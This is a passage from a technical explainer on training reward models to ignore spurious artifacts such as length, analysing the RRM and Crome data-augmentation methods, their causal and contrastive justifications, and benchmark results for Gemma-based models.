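In pairs 5 to 8, the winner is a response that the judge rejected. "Three minutes" beats four other responses even though three minutes would leave the yolk runny. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it in answer to that prompt.

This assumption is reasonable when both original responses are competent and differ mainly in detail. It is more doubtful when the rejected response is false. A cook who gets the irrelevant answer "It is Canberra." knows to ask again, but one who gets the false answer "Three minutes." may believe it, so a judge could reasonably prefer the irrelevant one. Liu and colleagues' reason also doesn't cover all of their data, because people wrote the responses in about 93,000 of the source pairs, which come from the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences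 dataset. The assumption fails most clearly for unsafe responses, as they acknowledge.

Deleting pairs 5 to 8 would fix this but upset the balance of wins and losses. Each chosen response would then win four non-contextual pairs and lose two, and each rejected response would lose two and win none. Whatever distinguishes chosen responses in general, such as length or bold type, would again predict the label. Deleting pairs 2 and 4 as well restores the balance. The remaining non-contextual pairs contain only chosen responses, each of which wins two pairs and loses two.

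### Keeping the pairs an ordinary model gets wrong

Many of the additions are too easy to be worth training on. An ordinary reward model will usually give a low score to a sentence about Canberra as an answer to a question about boiling an egg. Liu and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary pairwise ranking model on the original data and use it as a filter. They score a random half of the additions with it and keep a pair only if the predicted probability differs from the label by at least 0.2.

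In a non-contextual pair, the correct probability for the matched response is 1, so the pair is kept if the model gives that response a probability of 0.8 or less. In a neutral pair, where both responses are mismatched, the correct probability is 0.5, so the pair is kept if the model gives either response 0.7 or more. For a Bradley-Terry model, this means a non-contextual pair is kept if the matched response's reward is no more than 1.39 above the other's, and a neutral pair is kept if the two rewards differ by at least 0.85.

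| Stage | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Original data | about 700,000 |
| Additions, at 14 per original pair | 9.8 million |
| Random half that the ordinary model scores | 4.9 million |
| Additions kept | about 1.7 million |
| Final training data, including the originals | 2.4 million |

Liu and colleagues report the first and last figures, and the others follow from the recipe. About 35% of the scored additions survive. The scored half contains roughly 2.8 million non-contextual pairs and 2.1 million neutral ones. The neutral pairs probably survive more often, because ordinary reward models are fairly good at spotting mismatches but aren't trained to treat two irrelevant responses as equal. For example, if only 10% of the non-contextual pairs survived, about 68% of the neutral pairs must have.

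Most of the surviving non-contextual pairs have a matched response that looks unimpressive or a mismatched one that looks relevant. In the surviving neutral pairs, the ordinary model scores one irrelevant response much higher than the other. Training on these pairs makes sense if the aim is to correct the model's mistakes, but selecting them this way has two side effects.

One drawback of the filter is that it can miss small biases. Suppose the ordinary model adds half a point for bold type, and the two responses in a neutral pair differ in nothing else that affects its score. It then gives the bold response a probability of 0.62, which is only 0.12 above the correct value of 0.5, so the filter drops the pair. With a bonus of two points, the probability is 0.88 and the filter keeps the pair. Pairs in which other biases push the same way still provide some correction for a small bias, but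 the filter discards the clearest evidence of it. Best-of-N sampling can exploit a half-point bonus quite well if the responses otherwise have similar scores.

After filtering, a response's length again helps predict whether it was chosen. Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average in the original data, but Liu and colleagues found that they are shorter in the final data. The filter presumably caused this reversal by keeping pairs in which the ordinary model preferred a long mismatched response to a short matched one. The unfiltered non-contextual pairs can't explain it, because every response in them wins as often as it loses. The reversal offsets the original bias towards length, but nothing in the recipe ensures that the correction is the right size.

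Lowering the threshold would keep more of the small biases and more of the easy pairs. Another option is to make the pairs harder from the start. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, pairing responses with similar artifacts, so that a long response to the prompt would be compared with a long one taken from another prompt.

### Replacing the question instead

As part of a method called Crome, Srivastava and colleagues build neutral pairs by keeping two responses together and replacing the question.

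Many of the response pairs are new. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter for a good answer, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites existing responses, changing one quality at a time to make a chosen response worse or a rejected response better. After a check that the rewrite made the intended change, the original and the rewrite form a training pair in which the better response is known.

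A rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The version with improved accuracy adds that greenhouse gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation, which also makes it longer. A reward model could learn from this pair to reward accuracy or to reward length.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore also place pairs like this under an unrelated question and label them ties. They call these pairs irrelevant-query neutrals. Extra detail about greenhouse gases doesn't help someone who asked about something else, so the longer version should no longer get credit for it. They do the same with pairs from the original dataset. In one case, two similar summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a question about how programming differs between RS232 and RS485, two standards for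 connecting devices.

When the responses come from the original data, this is the same construction as pairs 9 and 10 in the table above. Crome adds the rewritten pairs, in which the two responses are much more alike than two independent answers would be. It omits non-contextual pairs and ties between responses to different questions, such as pairs 11 to 14. Srivastava and colleagues argue that comparing a relevant answer with an irrelevant one teaches the model only a basic sense of relevance, while their rewrites teach it which qualities make one relevant answer better than another.

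For a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of Δ between the two responses, the loss on a tie is:

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

Srivastava and colleagues give ties the same weight as other pairs. (Their published formula subtracts the tie loss from the total, which would reward large gaps, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.)

Srivastava and colleagues start from about 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The rewrites and the neutral pairs each add about ten times that number, so the data grows to 21 times its original size. The checks and a filter with the same 0.2 threshold as Liu and colleagues' reduce it to about 3.5 times the original size, roughly the final ratio for RRM. But Crome keeps only about one in eight of its added pairs. It also has the added cost of generating text, which they estimate at about $120 for some 600,000 rewritten responses,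 compared with about $300 for training an RRM on the same data.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question. One version paraphrases a response and labels the two wordings a tie. Another rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected response's style. These labels are correct only if the two responses in a pair have exactly the same content, and the researchers found that in the second version they often didn't. Replacing the question avoids this problem because the tie depends only on the new question being unrelated to both responses.

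### Random or similar prompts

Both methods take responses from unrelated prompts, so the labels are dependable and the mismatches are easy to spot. In Liu and colleagues' data, the format alone often reveals the mismatch. Their pairs come from eight datasets, including Reddit discussions and worked reasoning problems. Judging by the datasets' sizes, about three quarters of the shuffled responses come from a different dataset than the prompt they are paired with.

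Close matches are therefore rare. If 100 of 700,000 triples were about boiling eggs, the chance that at least two of them would land in the same row would be only about 4%. The filter can select the hardest pairs only from those the shuffle produces.

Taking the rejected response from a similar prompt makes the pair harder to rank. Suppose the dataset also contains a question about boiling an egg for a runny yolk, with the chosen response "About five minutes." For the question about a firm yolk, "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." should score higher than that response. To rank the two correctly, the reward model has to take into account which kind of yolk the prompt asks for, because both responses are about boiling eggs.

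Suppose instead that the similar question asks how long to boil an egg for egg salad, and that its chosen response is "About ten minutes." This also answers the firm-yolk question well. Pairing it with "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." gives a debatable label, and pairing it with "Three minutes." gives a wrong one, because the rule makes "Three minutes." the winner. Neutral pairs can be mislabelled too, since "About ten minutes." is more useful to the cook than an apology for missing a meeting, but the two are labelled a tie. With similar prompts, it is therefore safer to use only chosen responses and to leave out the neutral pairs.

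The Contrast Instructions benchmark gives some idea of how common such wrong labels could be. Shen and colleagues found that people picked the matched response for its similar prompts only 82.8% of the time. If all their mistakes came from guessing between responses that fit both prompts equally well, and half of those guesses were right, about a third of the pairs would have no correct answer. The real share is probably lower because people also make ordinary mistakes. The estimate also rests on a small sample. The responses in some of the published examples look interchangeable. One example asks for paraphrases of two tweets about the quarterback EJ Manuel, and both answers say that he was the first quarterback picked.

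Training on such pairs can nevertheless help. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on similar-prompt pairs from Stack Exchange and used it to train a policy. Human raters compared its answers to 500 questions with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. They preferred the new policy's answer for 42.2% of the questions and the other's for 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Average usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8% while relevance stayed at about 92%, so the gain came from answering the question better.

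Reward models trained in this way were about as accurate as before on ordinary preference pairs, so the usual accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. The comparison shows that similar prompts can be worth using even though some of the labels are wrong. It does not show that they are better than random ones, because it did not include a reward model trained on random mismatches.

Shuffling only within groups of prompts that share a dataset, task or language is a compromise. It removes the most obvious clues and keeps the balance of wins and losses, because each response still appears exactly once in each shuffled copy. Very small groups bring back the problems of similar prompts. A language model could also check each mismatched response and remove those that answer the new prompt, which would take more compute but allow closer matches.

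### When the construction goes wrong

If two triples in a row have the same prompt, the responses swapped between them as mismatches are real answers to it. Suppose the second triple repeats the first one's prompt and the third doesn't. Five of the six ties are then wrong, because only the third triple's two responses are equally irrelevant. Among the non-contextual pairs, the first triple's rejected response is labelled as better than the second's chosen response, which is probably also wrong.

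Repeated prompts hardly matter in a large, mixed dataset. UltraFeedback supplies about 340,000 of Liu and colleagues' source pairs, compared with the 60,000 that Srivastava and colleagues use, which suggests that the larger version has five or six pairs per prompt. But only about five of all the rows that begin with an UltraFeedback prompt would contain that prompt again. Repeats are a bigger problem in a narrow dataset. If 5% of 10,000 customer-support triples ask how to reset a password, about 49 of the rows that begin with this question will contain it again. Comparing the text of the prompts catches exact copies, but matching "How do I reset my password?" with "I forgot my password" requires a measure of similarity in meaning.

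Some responses are generic enough to fit many prompts. "Three minutes" is a decent answer to a question about steeping black tea, and "Could you give me more details?" is a reasonable reply to almost any vague request. If such a response comes from another prompt, the labelling rule can make it lose to a worse answer or tie with an irrelevant one. One way to find these responses is to score every response under several random prompts with an existing reward model. If a response scores almost as high there as under its own prompt, it probably isn't specific to that prompt and is better left out.

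In a conversation with several turns, the prompt has to include everything that came before the response. A last message such as "Make it shorter" doesn't show which text to shorten, so a response that shortens some other text would look like a good match. Datasets can also contain several triples from different points in one conversation. These share a subject and often the same facts, so a response from one point may be a good answer at another. Giving each conversation an identifier and never combining two triples with the same identifier prevents this.

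A reward model can reject some mismatched responses just by checking their language or format, such as a French response to an English prompt or computer code in response to a request for a poem. The labels on these pairs are usually correct, but the model can get them right without understanding the prompt or the response. If most of the data is in English, a random shuffle will give most French prompts a rejected response in English, and the model may learn little about comparing two French responses. Shuffling within each language solves this, as long as each language has enough prompts to avoid frequent near-duplicates.

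Filtering raises the share of wrong labels. The filter keeps pairs where an ordinary reward model disagrees with the label, which includes pairs where the model correctly prefers a good answer that was wrongly marked as a tie or a loser. If every wrongly labelled pair survives while only 35% of all pairs do, the share of wrong labels nearly triples. Any sample checked by hand should therefore come from the pairs that remain after filtering.

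## What the pairs teach and what they leave open

The added pairs rule out a reward model that gives every long response a bonus whatever the prompt, but not one that gives the bonus only to long responses that address the prompt. Best-of-N and DPO compare responses that address the prompt, so length could still affect those comparisons, although Liu and colleagues claim that training on the pairs removes the effect of artifacts on the preference.

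### The loss on a tie

The added pairs use the same loss as ordinary pairs, with a different target for ties. Let p be the probability the model gives to the first response winning. Let t be 1 if the label says it wins, 0 if it loses, and ½ for a tie:

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

With t = 1, this is the ordinary preference loss. With t = ½, it is the tie loss, −½[log p + log(1 − p)]. A pairwise ranking model outputs p directly. For a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of Δ, p is σ(Δ), which gives Srivastava and colleagues' formula from the previous section.

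The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the gap. For a Bradley-Terry model, the slope is σ(Δ) − t, where Δ is the gap and t is the target. Its magnitude is 0.88 for an ordinary pair with a gap of 2 in the wrong direction, 0.38 for a tie with a gap of 2, and only 0.12 for a tie with a gap of 0.5, so even the ties that the filter keeps do little to correct small biases.

When Lu and colleagues retrained RRM as a Bradley-Terry model, they penalized the squared reward gap on ties instead. The slope of this penalty is 2Δ, so at a gap of 2 it is 4, about ten times the slope of the tie loss if both have the same weight. The two versions of RRM could therefore differ in how nearly equal they make the scores of irrelevant responses.

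With either loss, a tie requires only that the two rewards be equal, so two irrelevant responses could both get a reward of 100. The non-contextual pairs push their rewards below those of the matched responses.

### The causal argument for the added pairs

Liu and colleagues justify their labels with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence others. X is the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ are the responses, and C is the preference label. S is the contextual signal, a number measuring how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. A is the artifact, a number that depends only on the two responses, such as their difference in length.

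```
X, Y₁, Y₂  →  S  →  C
    Y₁, Y₂  →  A  →  C    (the arrow from A to C is in dispute)
```

They assume that the prompt and responses affect the label only through S and A. They also assume that the data is faithful to the graph, meaning that two quantities are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

Their first proposition is the one about perfectly correlated signals: ordinary training cannot always reveal whether the arrow from A to C exists.

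Perfect correlation conflicts with the assumption of faithfulness, though Liu and colleagues don't mention this conflict. If A always equals 2S, for example, anyone who knows S also knows A, so A adds no information about the label even if the arrow exists. The assumption rules out such coincidences. A weaker version of the practical point still holds, since a correlation close to perfect would make the arrow very hard to detect.

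If the arrow is absent, A and C are related only because both depend on the responses. Two independence conditions follow:

- **Response condition:** once the two responses are known, A gives no further information about C.
- **Signal condition:** once S is known, A gives no further information about C.

Liu and colleagues use the response condition to motivate keeping the same two responses but changing the prompt, so that the label changes. For example, the two egg responses become a tie when the prompt asks for an apology. The researchers use the signal condition to motivate keeping a matched response as the winner and varying the loser, so that the artifact changes but the label doesn't.

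The paper's second proposition is that if a reward model is trained on the original data and the added pairs, there is no arrow from A to C. The one-sentence proof is by contradiction. If the arrow existed, the two conditions would fail, which would contradict the added pairs.

### Where the proof breaks down

The following objections are not in the RRM paper, but they follow from its definitions.

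The response condition holds whether or not the arrow exists, so it can't be used to test for the arrow. A depends only on the responses, so it is constant once they are fixed. For example, "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." is 13 words longer than "Three minutes." under every prompt and for every judge. A constant carries no information about the label, even if the judge chose entirely by length.

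In their proof of the first proposition, Liu and colleagues let A vary by writing it as a function of the prompt and the responses plus random noise. But an artifact that depends on the prompt no longer fits their definition, and a reward model that reads only text has no access to the noise.

Moving two responses to another prompt is still useful because it limits the reward gap that a model can learn if it ignores the prompt. Before filtering, the recipe labels each original pair of responses as a tie under two other prompts. A model that ignores the prompt has to give the pair the same probability under all three prompts. Its loss is lowest when that probability equals the average target, (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. Without the ties, it could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap.

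The signal condition does restrict the data, because it requires that length not help predict the winner among pairs with the same contextual signal. The added pairs satisfy it because the rule that labels them doesn't use length. But the training data still includes the original pairs with their original labels. If human judges preferred the longer of two equally helpful answers, the condition fails for those pairs, and the added pairs don't change that. Artifacts can influence the original labels without influencing the added ones, so the proof doesn't reach the contradiction it needs.

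The meaning of C also shifts. In the graph, C is the preference label, and training a reward model doesn't change how people chose. The useful claim would be that artifacts no longer affect the label the model predicts. Proving that would require showing that a model with the right outputs on irrelevant responses also has the right outputs on relevant ones, which the proof doesn't do.

The gap matters for how RRM compares with other methods. Liu and colleagues describe ODIN, which trains a quality score to be uncorrelated with length, as a special case of their framework. In their conference slides, they say they directly learn an artifact-free reward model and need no explicit length adjustment. But ODIN measures the correlation on the responses in the preference data, which answer their own prompts, so it acts directly on the length bias that matters. The added pairs act on that bias only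 indirectly, though they don't require anyone to specify which artifact to remove.

### What non-contextual pairs teach by themselves

We can work out exactly which score a Bradley-Terry model would learn from non-contextual pairs alone, given unlimited data and flexibility. Suppose the winner comes from p(y | x), the distribution of responses to prompt x, and the loser from p(y), the distribution of responses in the whole dataset.

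Take two responses a and b under prompt x, without knowing which is the matched one. Either a came from the prompt and b from the general pool, which has probability proportional to p(a | x) p(b), or the reverse, which has probability proportional to p(b | x) p(a). So:

P(a is matched) = p(a | x) p(b) / [ p(a | x) p(b) + p(b | x) p(a) ]

Let R(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y), which is how many times more common a response is under this prompt than in general. Dividing the top and bottom by p(a) p(b) gives:

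P(a is matched) = R(x, a) / [ R(x, a) + R(x, b) ] = σ( log R(x, a) − log R(x, b) )

This has the Bradley-Terry form, so the best possible reward is:

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) + k(x)

The term k(x) is a constant for each prompt that the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. The result is well known in contrastive learning, where a model learns to tell true pairs from random ones. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a family of losses that includes this one, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the same formula. Applying the result to RRM's pairs is a further step that the RRM paper doesn't take.

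The formula contains no term for quality. In RRM, p(y | x) covers chosen and rejected responses alike, since both win against mismatched ones. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, and that a response is equally likely under every prompt that can produce it. If M prompts can produce it, then R = 1,000/M. Under the question about a firm yolk, with k(x) = 0, the rewards could be:

| Response | Prompts that can produce it | Reward |
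|---|---|---|
| Boil the egg for ten minutes to get a firm yolk. | 1 | 6.91 |
| Boil the egg for three minutes to get a firm yolk. | 1 | 6.91 |
| Ten minutes. | 10 | 4.61 |
| Could you give me more details? | 500 | 0.69 |
| It is Canberra. | 1, but not this one | −∞ |

The true and false full sentences get the same reward. The false sentence scores 2.3 points higher than the correct but terse "Ten minutes." because the terse answer would also fit nine other questions. That gap corresponds to a 0.91 probability that the false sentence is preferred.

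By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y | x)/p(y) equals p(x | y)/p(x), so the reward is highest when a reader could guess the prompt from the response. A response can raise its reward by restating the question. Training only on non-contextual pairs would therefore encourage this new habit, which tends to make responses longer.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that relevance in this sense is different from quality. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the response fits the prompt. Like the density ratio, this error depends on how much the response reveals about its prompt, though the two are different quantities. On 300 preference pairs, the chosen response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. But the same decoder gave chosen responses a lower error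 than longer or more flattering rewrites of them 87.7% of the time. So the error reflects a real difference between texts, but not the one human judges cared about. In a larger set of 70,000 training pairs, chosen responses had slightly lower errors than rejected ones, but the two distributions overlapped almost completely.

A reward model can learn about quality only from the original pairs. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats chosen and rejected responses as samples from two different language models and derives the ordinary reward loss as a contrastive objective. If the samples are independent, the steps above give a best reward of log p₊(y | x) − log p₋(y | x), plus a term that depends only on x, where p₊ is the distribution of chosen responses and p₋ that of rejected ones. This reward captures quality, along with anything else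 that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, including their length.

### What the ties add

The same calculation works with neutral pairs included, although neither Liu and colleagues nor Ryu and colleagues carry it out. Let m be the number of neutral pairs for each non-contextual pair, and suppose that both responses in a neutral pair come independently from the general pool. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so the best probability becomes:

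P(a beats b) = [ R(x, a) + m ] / [ R(x, a) + R(x, b) + 2m ]

This also has the Bradley-Terry form, and the best reward is now:

r(x, y) = log( R(x, y) + m ) + k(x)

The recipe produces six neutral pairs for every eight non-contextual ones, so m = 0.75 before filtering. In the example, the reward of "It is Canberra." rises from −∞ to −0.29, and that of "Could you give me more details?" rises from 0.69 to 1.01. The other three rewards change by less than 0.01. The ties stop the rewards of irrelevant responses from falling indefinitely and bring them all to the same minimum, whatever the responses' length or format. The ties barely change the rewards of responses that fit the prompt.

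Ryu and colleagues use a similar device, which they call an anchor. They add a separate class for the case in which every response comes from the general pool, so their model outputs a third probability in addition to those for "first" and "second". This class determines the term k(x). A tie label cannot do this because it involves only the difference between two rewards.

The calculation describes an ideal model that can learn any function. This model treats each combination of a prompt and two responses separately and outputs the average label for it. The added data contains hardly any combinations in which both responses address the prompt, so for those the ideal model reproduces the human judges' choices, including any length bias. If RRM removes that bias, it does so because real networks, unlike the ideal model, apply what they learn from one kind of pair to another.

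### Three reward models compared

Three invented reward models make the problem concrete. Each gives 4 points to a response that addresses the prompt's subject and 0 to any other. They differ in how they award another 2 points:

- **Length everywhere** gives them to every response of more than five words.
- **Length on topic** gives them to responses of more than five words that address the prompt's subject.
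- **Correctness** gives them to responses that answer the prompt well.

The table shows the reward gaps under the question about a firm yolk. A positive gap favours the response named first.

| Pair | Label | Length everywhere | Length on topic | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Ten minutes, counted from..." against "Three minutes." | First wins | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-contextual: "Three minutes." against "Canberra. The federal..." | First wins | 2 | 4 | 4 |
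| Neutral: "Canberra. The federal..." against "It is Canberra." | Tie | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New: "Ten minutes." against "Three minutes, counted from when the water boils." | Not in training | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The neutral pair counts against the length-everywhere model, which gets four of the six ties wrong across the 14 additions for the egg question. The length-on-topic and correctness models both rank all eight non-contextual pairs correctly and give a gap of 0 on all six ties. But on the new pair, the length-on-topic model scores the false answer 2 points higher, as the length-everywhere model does.

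The case for RRM is strongest if the reward is the sum of a prompt-dependent part, c(x, y), and an artifact part, b(y), and c is the same for all irrelevant responses. A tie between two irrelevant responses then means b is equal for both. Since b doesn't depend on the prompt, the length bonus also disappears for relevant responses.

The argument depends on c being the same for all irrelevant responses, because any reward can be written as a sum of b and c. In the length-on-topic model, b adds 2 points to every long response, and c subtracts them if the response is irrelevant. The model therefore fits every tie but keeps the length bonus for relevant responses.

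The length-on-topic model does exactly what Srivastava and colleagues say their own ties teach. They write that placing two responses under an unrelated question trains the reward model to "disregard spurious differences when causal relevance is absent."

A pairwise ranking model can learn this solution even more easily than a Bradley-Terry model because it takes both responses as input. It can check whether either one is irrelevant and use length only when both are relevant.

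Real reward models probably start out closer to the length-everywhere model. Mao and colleagues found that reward gaps stayed centred on their original values under random prompts, which would not happen if the models ignored artifacts in irrelevant responses. About 1.7 million additions survive Liu and colleagues' filter, which also suggests this, because a length-on-topic model with large enough gaps would already rank them all correctly and the filter would keep none. The added pairs therefore have a real fault to correct. It is uncertain whether training moves the model towards correctness or only restricts its length bonus to relevant responses.

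### How far the correction carries over

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse how training on one pair changes the reward of a response that isn't in it. They consider a Bradley-Terry model that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h(x, y), and multiplies each number by a learned weight to get the reward. If training adjusts only these weights, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by:

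η σ(−Δ) × ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here η is the step size, Δ is the current gap on the training pair, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The reward of y′ rises if its list is more like the chosen response's list than the rejected response's.

Replacing σ(−Δ) with ½ − σ(Δ) extends the formula to ties, which Razin and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a model gives a long irrelevant response a higher reward than a short irrelevant one. Training on this pair with a tie label reduces the gap. It also reduces the gap between a long and a short relevant response, but only if the network represents the difference between long and short similarly in both cases.

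In a simple case, the network has three features: whether a response is on topic, whether it is long, and whether it is both. The second feature gives a bonus to every long response, and the third gives one only to long responses that are on topic. Suppose also that the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs and that the two responses in each pair differ only in length.

| Training data and features | Length gap, irrelevant responses | Length gap, relevant responses |
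|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only, without the third feature | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two ties per original pair, without the third feature | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Two ties per original pair, with the third feature | 0 | 0.41 |

These are the gaps at the end of training, when the loss is at its minimum. Without the third feature, the model has to use the same length bonus everywhere, so the bonus ends up between the value that fits the original pairs and the value that fits the ties. Its target is the average of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.533, which gives a gap of 0.13. Dilution therefore removes about two thirds of the bias. With the third feature, the model can fit both kinds of data, and the entire bias returns for relevant responses.

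Even then, the ties affect the course of training. Without ties, the original pairs raise the weights of the second and third features together, and both contribute to the length gap between relevant responses. If ties hold the second weight near zero, only the third grows, so the gap at first widens about half as fast. Stopping training early could preserve part of this benefit.

Liu and colleagues train for one pass through the data, which they found worked best. About 700,000 of the 2.4 million training pairs are original, so an average batch of 128 pairs contains about 37 of them. The model still trains on every original pair once, as it would in ordinary training. But the optimizer, AdamW, rescales its steps so that their size depends little on the gradient's size, and the original pairs probably account for a smaller share of each step. This weakens what the model learns from them about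 length, and it could weaken what it learns from them about quality too.

The type of reward model may also matter. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that have a separate scoring layer with implicit ones, which use the probability ratio from the DPO loss as the reward. They trained both to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases. The models with a scoring layer ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. An implicit model's reward depends more on the exact words of a response, so a correction learned from irrelevant responses might not carry over to relevant ones that are worded differently. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not involve mismatched responses.

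More direct evidence about the length bonus has to come from pairs in which both responses address the prompt. Original pairs in which the shorter response won provide some, because the length-on-topic model gets them wrong. A tie between a long and a short answer with the same content would also provide some, because that model scores the two answers 2 apart. Srivastava and colleagues tried ties between relevant responses, although it is hard to keep the content equal. Of the variants they compared, these ties did best on a benchmark that rewords or reformats test cases without changing their meaning, and ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

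They also prove, for an idealized model, that training can recover what truly determines quality even when there are many irrelevant attributes. But their theorem is about rewritten responses that differ from the originals in exactly one attribute, so it doesn't cover ties under unrelated questions.

Liu and colleagues found that policies produced shorter responses with RRM than with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that real networks carry over at least part of the correction. How much they carry over depends on the network, the proportion of original pairs and the length of training, so it has to be measured for each reward model. The test needs two responses that both answer the prompt and differ in the artifact but not in quality. Two responses under an unrelated prompt can't distinguish the length-on-topic model from the correctness model, because both give a gap of 0 there.

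## The first experiments with RRM

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from the same language model. They measured how often each picked the better response on a benchmark and how good a policy each produced. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, and all its results are for language models from 2024.

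### Data, models and settings

RLHFlow, an open-source project for training reward models, had assembled the preference data from eight public datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | General instructions |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | Reasoning problems |
| HH-RLHF-Helpful | 115,396 | Conversations with an assistant |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 93,301 | Reddit discussions |
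| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Instructions, with human ratings |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Safety |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | Longer conversations |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | General instructions |

These add up to about 796,000 pairs. RLHFlow removed pairs whose two responses had similar ratings, because their labels are more likely to be wrong, and this left about 700,000.

Both reward models are pairwise ranking models that start from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. The ordinary one is trained for one pass over the original pairs, and RRM for one pass over the 2.4 million pairs left after filtering. Both use the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 128 pairs, so RRM gets about 18,750 updates and the ordinary model about 5,500.

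The policies also started from Gemma-2-9b-it. In best-of-N, the reward model chose among 8 or 64 of Gemma's responses. For DPO, Gemma generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model compared all ten possible pairs, and the prompt and its best and worst responses formed a training triple. DPO ran for at most two passes with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

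RewardBench has four categories, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the category scores. Guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models built on Gemma-2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters.

| Category | 9B ordinary | 9B RRM | Change | 2B ordinary | 2B RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 | 96.49 | 97.21 | +0.72 |
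| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 | 42.54 | 49.01 | +6.47 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 | 72.70 | 72.71 | +0.01 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 | 72.30 | 70.08 | −2.22 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 | 71.01 | 72.25 | +1.24 |

(The paper's caption for the 2B results gives the average gain as 1.75%, which is the 1.24 points as a share of the ordinary model's 71.01.)

Chat Hard accounts for 3.51 points of the larger model's 3.54-point gain. The improvement in Safety roughly offsets the losses in Chat and Reasoning. Chat Hard includes pairs in which the worse response looks attractive, so a model that has learned fewer artifacts would likely improve there.

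However, the ordinary 9B model's score of 51.54 on Chat Hard is surprisingly low. RLHFlow trained its own pairwise model on the same dataset, without any added pairs, starting from the 8B version of Llama 3. The model card *pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B-GGUF*, for a compressed copy of that model, lists scores of 98.6 on Chat, 65.8 on Chat Hard, 89.6 on Safety and 94.9 on Reasoning, which average 87.2. This ordinary reward model matched RRM on Chat Hard and beat it on everything else. Ordinary training on this data therefore need not end up near chance on Chat Hard, and part of RRM's gain may come from repairing a weakness specific to the Gemma baseline. The added pairs may still help, since the two experiments used different starting models and training code.

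The loss on Reasoning is larger than it looks, because the 9B model's error rate rises from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why RRM doesn't improve Reasoning, but not why it makes it worse. Dilution is a more likely cause. UltraInteract supplies about a fifth of the original pairs but only about 6% of RRM's training data. Most of the rest trains the model to recognize which problem a response is about, which doesn't help it tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Reasoning also falls for the 2B model, so the loss probably isn't due to chance in one training run.

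For the 2B model, the improvement on Chat Hard only brings it from below chance to roughly chance, and Safety doesn't move.

### Effects on the policies

The main test of the policies is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges a policy's responses against GPT-4's on 805 prompts. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. Such judges tend to favour longer responses, so researchers also use the length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes this as using a logistic regression to separate the effect of length on the judge's choices from the effect of quality, and then to predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

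Each cell below gives the result with the ordinary reward model, followed by the result with RRM. Lengths are average numbers of characters.

| Reward model size and policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, DPO | 33.46 → 52.49 | 41.07 → 43.31 | 2,416 → 1,723 |
| 9B, best-of-8 | 36.87 → 47.68 | 50.14 → 53.19 | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| 9B, best-of-64 | 40.52 → 62.82 | 57.62 → 63.03 | 2,992 → 1,770 |
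| 2B, best-of-8 | 44.21 → 54.37 | 45.83 → 47.19 | 2,264 → 1,749 |
| 2B, best-of-64 | 47.32 → 60.42 | 52.23 → 56.50 | 2,316 → 1,870 |

In every row, RRM scores higher on both win rates and gives shorter responses. The length-controlled win rate rises by 10 to 22 points, but the raw win rate rises by only 1 to 5.

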